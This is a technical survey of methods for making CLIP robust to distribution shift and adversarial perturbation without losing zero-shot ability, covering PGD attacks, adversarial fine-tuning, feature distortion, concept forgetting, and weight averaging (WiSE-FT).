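# Making large pretrained models robust while keeping their zero-shot and transfer abilities: partial updates and teacher-student distillation

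## Pretrained models, zero-shot prediction and two kinds of robustness

A pretrained model is a neural network trained once on a large, general collection of data so that other people can reuse it for many tasks. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a standard example in computer vision. It can sort photographs into categories it was not specifically trained to recognise. However, its accuracy falls on blurred or otherwise corrupted images, and drops to almost nothing when an attacker adjusts the pixels to fool it. Further training, or fine-tuning, can fix much of this, but it often weakens the general ability that made the model useful.

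Researchers have tried several ways to get the robustness without that loss. One is to average the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original. Another is to penalise the model for drifting away from an unchanged copy of itself. A third, called a partial update, changes only a few of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A fourth, knowledge distillation, trains the model to match a second model that is already robust. All four rely on the same few definitions and measurements.

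### How CLIP classifies an image

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, and its text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 for CLIP) and adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

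No fixed list of classes enters this training. The user supplies the list afterwards, by putting each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and passing the resulting texts through the text encoder. CLIP's prediction is the class whose text has the highest similarity to the image. A softmax turns the similarities s₁, …, s_K into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(a·sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a·sⱼ)

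The factor a is a scale that CLIP learns during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100.

Suppose that the image shows a dog, the three candidate classes are dog, cat and truck, and the similarities (invented here) are 0.27, 0.24 and 0.19. With a = 100, the softmax gives dog 95.2%, cat 4.7% and truck 0.03%. The scale turns differences of a few hundredths into near-certainty; with a = 1, the same similarities would give 35%, 34% and 32%. If an attacker then changes the pixels slightly, so that the dog similarity falls to 0.24 and the cat similarity rises to 0.26, CLIP predicts "cat" with 88% confidence.

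Two later papers, *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), leave the scale out of their formulas. This does not change the predicted class, but it changes the probabilities and any training loss that depends on them.

Used this way, CLIP's best version reached 76.2% on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. That matches the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images, none of which CLIP used. Part of CLIP's accuracy came from the wording of the class descriptions. The template alone added 1.3 points over bare class names, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Zero-shot accuracy therefore depends on both the model and its prompts, so two papers that test the same CLIP can report different numbers.

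Zero-shot accuracy here means a model's accuracy on a dataset without any training or tuning on that dataset's labelled examples. The model may still have seen similar images during pretraining, since 400 million web images include many dogs, for example. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was weak on satellite images, counting objects and detecting tumours in tissue samples. They also measured generality through transfer learning, keeping the image encoder fixed and training a new classifier on its features with the new task's labelled data. In that test, CLIP's features beat those of the best ImageNet model of the time on 21 of 27 datasets.

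### Distribution shift and adversarial perturbation

"Robustness" covers two properties that are easy to confuse. A distribution shift is a difference between training and test data that no attacker has designed, such as fog, an odd camera angle, or a drawing in place of a photograph. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone has chosen to make the model err. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference as one between an average and a worst case. For a classifier f, an image x with label y, and corruptions c drawn from a set C, the two quantities are roughly:

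corruption robustness = average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

A model that fails on one of fifteen corruptions loses at most a fifteenth of its score, but in adversarial evaluation it fails on an image if even one of the astronomically many permitted perturbations δ causes an error.

Most of the test sets for distribution shift are variations on ImageNet.

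| Test set | What it changes |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by ImageNet's own procedure |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, added to ImageNet's validation images |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of 200 classes |
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, from 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches in place of photographs |
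| ObjectNet | Backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these, and its result was the most surprising. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave labellers the same instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, from 83% to 72% for the best model. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than overfitting to the old test set. The size of the drop is open to dispute. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a re-analysis that reduces it to 3.6 points by correcting for statistical biases in the new set.

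ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Scores from different papers may not be comparable because there is more than one scoring convention. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early network, so lower is better. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) uses plain mean accuracy over 19 corruption types, so higher is better.

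The "A" in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", which is misleading because the images are unmodified photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs and discarded those that ResNet-50 models classified correctly. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures. The filter left 8,925, and after a further automatic cut they picked 80 by hand. The whole set has 7,500 images. They estimate human accuracy on it at about 90%, while DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored around 2%. ResNet-50's own low score follows from how the images were selected, so it shouldn't count as evidence.

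ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of the kind that ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out. ObjectNet's makers crowd-sourced new photographs and controlled the background, rotation and viewpoint, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).

Accuracy on these sets does not always change in the same direction. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts. They then trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, to 85.4%, and also improved on ImageNet-V2, but it fell on ImageNet-R (by 4.7 points), ObjectNet (3.8), ImageNet-Sketch (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9). These drops occurred even though the image encoder was not changed. Full fine-tuning, which may change every parameter, can reduce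 accuracy under shift even more.

Robustness to natural shifts and robustness to attackers have to be tested separately, because neither is a reliable guide to the other. Zero-shot CLIP does unusually well on natural shifts, yet Xing and colleagues measured its average accuracy over 16 datasets at 61.5% on clean images and 2.7% on images that an attacker had changed by at most 1/255 of the pixel range. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training, the main defence against such attacks. Its error on ImageNet-R was 68.6%, against 63.9% for the ordinary network, and its error on normal photographs of the same 200 classes was 25.1%, against 7.9%. The gap between the two errors shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because error rose more on the normal photographs, so the smaller gap is not an improvement. Some robustness does carry over in particular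 cases. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already got around, made predictions noticeably steadier under everyday perturbations.

### Attacks, and training against them

The attack budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 allows a shift of one level. Work on CLIP mostly uses budgets of 1/255, 2/255 or 4/255. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through the model.

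With that access, the common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool. It starts from the image, or from a random point within the budget. It computes how the model's loss L would change with each pixel, moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then clips any pixel that has left the permitted range. Then it repeats:

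xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, which stay fixed while the image changes, and Π stands for the clipping. In the three-class example, each step would push the image's embedding slightly away from "a photo of a dog" and towards the nearest wrong class.

PGD can miss. If it finds no harmful δ, one may still exist, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one, and a short or badly tuned attack makes the bound loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to take the tuning out of the experimenter's hands. It combines four attacks:

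- A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It halves the step when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far, and it maximises the cross-entropy loss.
- The same algorithm with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. This loss depends on ratios of differences between the model's raw scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on it. Cross-entropy lacks that property, and a very confident model can flatten its gradient to zero and leave PGD nothing to follow.
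- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the difference was more than 10 points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its test and covered more than 120 defences by the time *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) was published.

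Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately for each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the attacked images instead of the clean ones. The attacks have to be regenerated as the network changes, which makes the procedure slow. Adversarial fine-tuning applies this procedure to CLIP, with θ as the weights of the image encoder, L as the cross-entropy of CLIP's softmax, and the class texts kept fixed. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, so using a small robust teacher for a large model seems odd at first.

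### The distillation loss

In knowledge distillation a student model learns from a teacher's outputs as well as from the labels. The basic loss for one image has two terms:

L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, q) + λ · T² · KL( p(T) ‖ q(T) )

The first term is the usual cross-entropy between the correct label y and the student's probabilities q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ), which is zero when the student's distribution equals the teacher's and grows as they become more different. This term uses softened distributions p(T) and q(T), obtained by dividing the teacher's and student's raw scores by a temperature T before the softmax. The factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients that softening produces, and λ sets the weight of the teacher relative to the labels.

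In the three-class example, with CLIP as the teacher, the raw scores for dog, cat and truck are 27, 24 and 19. At T = 1 the teacher's output is nearly a plain label, 95.2% dog. At T = 4 it becomes 62% dog, 29% cat and 8% truck, so the student also learns that this dog looks much more like a cat than like a truck. The formula does not require the teacher to be larger than the student or better at the task, and it does not fix which images the two models receive. Most robust variants of distillation feed attacked images to one or both of them.

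### Three numbers that belong together

A method in this field has to report clean accuracy (on unaltered inputs), robust accuracy (on corrupted or attacked ones, and it should be clear which), and accuracy on tasks outside the tuning data. Any one of them can mislead. The figures in this table are invented:

| Model | Clean accuracy, tuning task | Accuracy under attack, tuning task | Clean accuracy, other tasks |
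|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 1% | 62% |
| Method A | 78% | 2% | 56% |
| Method B | 72% | 50% | 38% |
| Method C | 64% | 35% | 59% |

Method A is best in the first column, Method B in the second, and the unmodified original model in the third. Method C is not best in any column, but it is the only one that gains substantial robustness while keeping most of the model's original abilities.

Real results look much like Method B. Xing and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a small relative of ImageNet, using its labels. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 70.9%, and accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 rose from 0.2% to 48.6%. On 16 other datasets, accuracy under attack also rose, from 2.7% to 26.5%, but average clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 40.3%. Testing only on TinyImageNet would have missed this drop.

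One of the 16 datasets, PCAM, accounts for about 3 of the 24 points by which the average robust accuracy rose. The task is to decide whether a tissue image contains a tumour, so random guessing scores about 50%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy barely falls under attack, from 50.0% to 48.2%, but only because it was already at chance on clean images.

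## Why fine-tuning a whole model erodes what it could already do

Radford and colleagues trained a new classifier on CLIP's unchanged features, which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy under natural distribution shift. They also trained classifiers on smaller samples of 1 to 128 labelled images per class, and found that CLIP's robustness advantage over ordinary models of equal ImageNet accuracy shrank as the training data grew. With 16 images per class, the classifier only matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and was already less robust. They did not know whether training the encoder as well would have the same effect.

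Later measurements suggest that it does, although the usual average understates the damage. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that full fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.3%, while its average over four shifted test sets barely moved, from 59.5% to 59.1%. But one of the four is ImageNet-V2, a near-copy of ImageNet, on which accuracy rose 9.8 points. Over the other three (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch), the average fell from 58.7% to 55.0%. Some of CLIP's robustness does survive fine-tuning, and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that fine-tuned CLIP models still hold up much better under natural shifts than networks trained on ImageNet alone.

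### Feature distortion

The best-known explanation comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe, which freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its features. Their theory uses a model simple enough to analyse, f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns the input into features and the vector v plays the part of the classifier. With training inputs as the rows of X and their targets in Y, the loss is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient with respect to B is

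∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

Every row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0 and the gradient step does not change Bu. Training therefore changes the features only in directions that the tuning data span. It also changes the classifier v, which applies to all inputs.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows why fine-tuning the whole model does harm. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has found exactly the right feature, x₁ + x₂, so B = (1, 1). The model only has to learn v = 2. The tuning data contain a single input, (1, 0), with target 2, and the classifier starts at v = 0.

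A linear probe keeps B fixed and moves v to 2, which gives the true rule everywhere. Full fine-tuning changes both v and B. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises v to 0.4 and leaves B unchanged, because the gradient with respect to B is proportional to v, which starts at 0. The second step raises v to 0.72 and the first entry of B to 1.128. The second entry never changes, since x₂ is zero in the tuning data. Training ends when v times the first entry equals 2. For very small steps, v² minus the square of the first entry stays at its initial value of −1, so v ends at about 1.25 and B at about (1.60, 1).

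| Method | v | B | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Linear probe | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | 2 | 1.25 |

Both methods fit the tuning data perfectly, but full fine-tuning predicts 1.25 for (0, 1) instead of 2. The feature grew in one direction, so the classifier weight v stopped at 1.25 instead of rising to 2. The feature did not grow in the other direction, so the smaller v makes the prediction for (0, 1) too low. Stopping early would not have helped, because that prediction equals v throughout tuning, and v climbs from 0 to only 1.25.

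Kumar and colleagues prove a general version, a lower bound on the squared error L_ood under shift that holds at every moment of training:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here k is the number of features, w\* the true rule and ε the error of the pretrained features. The factor σ_min(Σ) measures how far the shifted data extend in their weakest direction, and θ_max is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions that the tuning data miss. The term a practitioner can influence is φ, the mismatch between the starting classifier v₀ and the right one v\*, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|. If the starting classifier is right, φ is zero and the bound no longer implies any error.

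This suggests training the classifier first, with the encoder frozen, and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, v would already be 2 when full fine-tuning began, so the loss would be zero and no parameters would change. Kumar and colleagues tested this method on six tuning datasets and ten shifted test sets. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on the tuning distributions and 59.3% under shift, compared with 82.9% and 66.2% for the linear probe. Training the classifier first beat both, with 85.7% and 68.9%, and took about as much computation as full fine-tuning. Others had already used the two-step method as a rule of thumb, and Kumar and colleagues presented it in 2022 as a first step rather than the best available method.

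The starting classifier may also explain why two papers report very different accuracy on ImageNet-R. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a randomly initialized classifier and got 81.7% on ImageNet but only 52.4% on ImageNet-R. The fully fine-tuned model in Morelli and colleagues' comparison has almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 81.3%, but gets 71.3% on ImageNet-R. CLIP is commonly fine-tuned starting from the text embeddings of the class names, which already make a decent classifier. If the second model was trained this way, the theory predicts that it would do better on ImageNet-R, though other training details could also contribute.

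The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. On a dataset of 17 kinds of animal, fine-tuning moved the features of images from the tuning distribution by 0.0188 on average, and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of the tuning images moved more, as expected, but in the linear model features outside the span of the tuning data should not move at all, and those of the shifted images moved 89% as far. Perhaps the shifted images share most of their directions with the tuning images. Classifier-first training moved both sets of features 17 to 19 times less, which fits the theory better.

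The theory also requires good pretrained features and a large shift. With an older, weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning beat the linear probe under shift by 71% to 66%. The same would happen in the toy example if pretraining had found x₁ + 2x₂. For the input (0, 1), where the true value is 2, the probe would predict 4 and full fine-tuning 2.5. Fine-tuning also beat the probe when the shift was small, by 92.3% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, a close replica of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10.

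### Concept forgetting

Kumar and colleagues tested the same classes under new conditions. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, looked at different tasks altogether, for example whether a CLIP tuned on satellite images can still tell traffic signs apart. They call the loss concept forgetting and measure it with linear probes. For a dataset D that played no part in the tuning,

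Δ(D) = probe accuracy on D with the tuned encoder − probe accuracy on D with the original encoder

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, which is similar to ViT-B/16 but uses coarser 32 × 32 pixel patches, on ten datasets in turn. Each cell below gives accuracy on the tuning task, then the average Δ on the other datasets, where a negative value means forgetting.

| Tuned on | Full fine-tuning from the text-derived classifier | Classifier first | Classifier first, with feature penalty |
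|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.3% / −11.1 | 97.5% / −8.7 | 97.0% / −0.3 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.7% / −8.8 | 99.7% / −6.0 | 99.5% / +2.6 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.5% / −5.9 | 98.5% / −0.9 | 97.8% / +1.3 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98.8% / −5.7 | 98.9% / −3.8 | 98.2% / +1.3 |
| ImageNet | 82.0% / −1.3 | 82.1% / −0.9 | 82.2% / +0.4 |

Training the classifier first reduced forgetting on all ten tuning datasets, which supports the distortion theory, but a good deal remained on most of them, so a poor starting classifier can't be the only cause. Tuning on narrow datasets, such as house numbers, caused far more forgetting than tuning on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Forgetting was slightly lower in the larger model. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP's ViT-L/14 lost 2.3 points on five other datasets, while the smaller ViT-B/32 lost 3.0.

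The last column adds a penalty for moving away from the frozen original. An older method penalises the distance between the two models' weights. It reduced forgetting, often at some cost on the tuning task. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that weights are the wrong thing to hold on to, because very different weights can compute nearly the same function. They penalise the distance between features instead:

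L = cross-entropy + λ · average over tuning images of ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀(x)‖²

Φ(x) joins features from several layers of the model being tuned, and Φ₀(x) does the same for the original. The penalty is computed only on tuning images, so it doesn't require the original pretraining data, which are often unavailable. Even so, a model tuned on satellite photographs also kept its features on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs.

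Morelli and colleagues confirm the main point on ImageNet. They measured the change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two models' tables of similarities between all pairs of images. CKA is 1 if the tables agree, and rotating or uniformly rescaling all the features does not change it. Full fine-tuning reduced the CKA of the final features with those of the original model to 0.40. A squared penalty on changes to those features kept it at 1.00 and gave better accuracy than unpenalised tuning, with 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% on the four shifts.

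Mukhoti and colleagues found that preserving only the last layer did little against concept forgetting, whereas Morelli and colleagues recovered most of the robustness by penalising only the final features. Both results could be right, because Mukhoti's group measured probe accuracy on unrelated tasks and Morelli's group measured accuracy on shifted ImageNet classes.

### Which internal changes predict the loss

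Measuring forgetting normally takes labelled data from other tasks. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, tested whether unlabelled images from the tuning task could give a warning instead. Xia tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 for six epochs (passes through the data) on EuroSAT (1,600 images) and on Oxford-IIIT Pets (1,480 images of cat and dog breeds). Xia used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains small added low-rank matrices, on each dataset, with four learning rates and three random seeds, for 48 runs in total. The outcome was retention, the share of CLIP's original zero-shot accuracy that remained after tuning. This was measured on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, and where CLIP's original accuracy was 61.3%.

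Xia compared four signals, all relative to the original model:

- CKA, averaged over the encoder's 12 blocks.
- Embedding drift, one minus the cosine similarity between an image's old and new embeddings.
- The relative change in the encoder's weights.
- The change in attention entropy. In each block, a summary token distributes its attention over the image patches in shares aⱼ that add up to 1, and the entropy −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ is high when the attention is spread widely and low when it sits on a few patches.

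Over the 48 runs, the rank correlation with retention (1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones) was 0.96 for CKA, −0.92 for embedding drift, −0.84 for weight change and only 0.36 for attention entropy. The weak correlation for attention entropy only partly supports the study's initial hypothesis that forgetting goes with attention narrowing to fewer patches.

Changes in attention entropy don't reliably indicate forgetting because their sign varies with the dataset, method and learning rate. On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning spread attention out at the lowest learning rate (+1.5%) and narrowed it at the highest (−2.3%), while LoRA spread it out more as the learning rate rose. On Pets, both methods narrowed it. In one EuroSAT comparison, full fine-tuning and LoRA changed entropy by nearly the same amount (+0.99% and +0.98%) but retained 41% and 86% of CLIP's accuracy, respectively. Within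 a single dataset and method, entropy tracks forgetting (average strength 0.86), but using it requires knowing which sign to expect. When the sign is fixed in advance, the average strength drops to 0.39, compared with 0.79 for CKA.

The last six blocks determined the sign in every run. Xia's explanation is that land-use classes depend on texture across the whole picture and pet breeds on a single object. If so, attention should widen for DTD, a dataset of textures, and narrow for traffic signs. Xia tested this with 48 more runs on these two datasets. The late blocks spread attention out in 7 of 8 DTD configurations and in none of the 8 for traffic signs. The separation was weaker on ViT-B/16, so the explanation is plausible but not settled. CKA again ranked the new runs well, at 0.95.

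CKA after the first epoch predicted final retention as accurately as CKA at the end of training. This may depend on the schedule, since the typical run made 40% of its total weight change in that epoch. The size of the weight change predicts retention less reliably. Tuning only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than one of the full fine-tuning settings did, but it retained 84% of CLIP's accuracy, compared with 22% for that full fine-tuning setting. This agrees with Mukhoti and colleagues' argument for monitoring features.

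The comparison of the two tuning methods uses, for each, the learning rate with the best validation accuracy on the tuning task.

| Tuned on | Full fine-tuning: accuracy | Full fine-tuning: retention | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 97.2% | 41.2% | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Pets | 88.3% | 21.8% | 89.9% | 97.7% |
| DTD | 71.8% | 21.4% | 71.2% | 85.0% |
| GTSRB | 94.6% | 7.0% | 80.8% | 67.2% |

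LoRA forgot much less on the first three datasets at similar accuracy. The traffic-sign row is harder to interpret because LoRA also learned much less there. In all four rows, LoRA's chosen learning rate was the highest tried, so a higher rate might have increased both accuracy and forgetting. Measured forgetting also depends on the test dataset. The EuroSAT model that kept 41% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 kept 84% on Food-101, a dataset of food images.

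Xia, a high school student and the sole author, released the code and acknowledges limits including a single model family, short training and purely correlational evidence. The data clearly distinguish CKA from attention entropy as a predictor of forgetting, but not from embedding drift or weight change. It seems safest to conclude that representation drift predicts forgetting, without favoring any one measure of drift.

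### Forgotten, or only misaligned?

Fine-tuning can make zero-shot accuracy collapse either by misaligning the image features with the classifier or by erasing information from the features, which is forgetting in the strict sense. Suppose that CLIP's text embeddings for "dog" and "cat" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that dog images lie near the first and cat images near the second. If tuning swaps the two coordinates of every image embedding, CLIP labels every dog a cat and every cat a dog, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. A new linear classifier would restore 100%, because no information has been lost. If tuning instead moves all dog and cat images to the same point, no classifier can separate them.

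Linear probes can show whether fine-tuning has damaged an encoder's features. Mukhoti and colleagues' Δ compares the accuracy of probes trained on the original and the tuned encoder with the same data. If zero-shot accuracy falls but probe accuracy doesn't, the only change is that the features no longer match the text embeddings. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) had already used this comparison to define forgetting in models that learn one task after another.

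Research on machine unlearning, which deliberately removes a class from a model, shows that a model can stop predicting a class while its features still distinguish it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), accuracy on the airplane class of CIFAR-10 dropped to almost zero within a few training steps, but a probe still recognised airplanes nearly as well as before. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern for image-text models, where the link to the text broke but the visual features stayed separable. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) studied models that learn tasks in sequence and rehearse stored examples from earlier tasks. A few examples were enough to protect the features of pretrained models, but the classifier needed many more.

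Xia's retention figures come from zero-shot accuracy, so they combine genuine forgetting with misalignment between image and text features. A rough comparison suggests that misalignment accounts for a large part of the loss, though the training recipes differ. After full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, Xia's ViT-B/32 fell from 61% to about 25% on CIFAR-100, a loss of 36 points. Mukhoti and colleagues also tuned a ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT, and its probe accuracy fell by an average of 5.7 points over eight datasets, including CIFAR-100. The features in Xia's runs changed by more than a rotation, because CKA, which ignores rotation, fell to 0.80. Genuine forgetting also occurs in models pretrained on images alone. Two such models, DINOv2 and MAE, lost 2.7 and 5.1 points of probe accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet.

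Misalignment is a less obvious explanation when training continues to match images with texts. In *CLIP-FMoE*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tuned parts of both encoders of CLIP ViT-L/14 on images with detailed, machine-written captions. They call this baseline "fine-tuning", but it is a partial update that trains 64.5 million of 427.6 million parameters. Average zero-shot accuracy over 11 datasets still fell from 69.6% to 66.1%. It dropped by 9.6 points on flower species and 8.8 on car models, but rose by 3.6 on scenes and 2.6 on EuroSAT. The average score for finding the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption, rose from 74.0 to 81.6. The model had become better at matching full descriptions but worse at naming fine-grained categories. Zero-shot scores alone can't show whether the model lost the features that distinguish one flower from another, or kept them but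 no longer matches them to the right names.

Probes also have limits. They need labelled data, and with enough of it a probe can rebuild a distinction from features that have become quite faint. They also usually test only the last layer. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fits a probe after every layer and keeps the best result, so it counts information that survives anywhere in the network. Telling misaligned features from lost ones matters because a new classifier is enough if the features are intact, but lost features have to be restored from the original model, for instance by averaging its weights with the tuned ones.

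## Averaging the original and the fine-tuned weights

A simple way to restore what fine-tuning damaged is to mix the tuned model's weights with those of the original. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, called their version WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual. For CLIP, they used the text embeddings of the class names as the starting classifier, then trained the classifier and the image encoder together, typically for ten epochs.
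2. Average every weight with its original value:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ is the original model, θ₁ is the fine-tuned model, and α is a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1 shared by all weights. If a weight was 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.50 after it, α = 0.25 gives 0.35 and α = 0.5 gives 0.40.

The result is one network of the usual size, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before. Trying another α requires another evaluation but no training. However, the method still requires a full fine-tuning run to produce θ₁, and an original model that can already attempt the task, as CLIP can, because the average includes the classifier's weights.

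### The 2021 results

Wortsman and colleagues' main experiment fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| α | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 76.6% | 73.3% |
| 0.2 | 83.2% | 76.7% |
| 0.35 | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.65 | 87.1% | 75.5% |
| 0.8 | 86.9% | 73.3% |
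| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

As α increases, ImageNet accuracy rises steeply, matches the fine-tuned model's at α = 0.40, peaks from 0.60 to 0.70, and then drops by about a point. Accuracy under distribution shift peaks at α = 0.35 and then falls increasingly fast. From α = 0.45 to 0.75, the averaged model is more accurate than both the original and the fine-tuned model on both measures.

The gain from averaging remains without ImageNet-V2, the near-copy of ImageNet that made full fine-tuning look better. Average accuracy under distribution shift is then 76.3% at α = 0.5, compared with 74.0% for the original model and 66.6% for the fine-tuned model.

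Wortsman and colleagues recommended α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the task. That works well for CLIP but lowers ImageNet accuracy for some other models. With ALIGN, a similar image-text model, accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet and rose by 3.4 under distribution shift. With a large network pretrained on labelled images, it fell by 2.5 points on ImageNet and rose by 2.3 under shift.

Averaging also improved on fine-tuning by a reported 2 to 23 points on six other shifts. The largest gain was on YTBB-Robust, which tests whether predictions stay correct across neighbouring video frames. Training only a classifier had cut the score there from 95.8% to 66.5%, and averaging recovered most of that loss, raising the score to 89.7%.

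Fine-tuning with learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶ gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart, but accuracies under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. Such training details may also help explain why Kumar and colleagues and Morelli and colleagues report such different ImageNet-R accuracies for fully fine-tuned models. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 from a text-derived classifier and got 65.6%, which is between the two.

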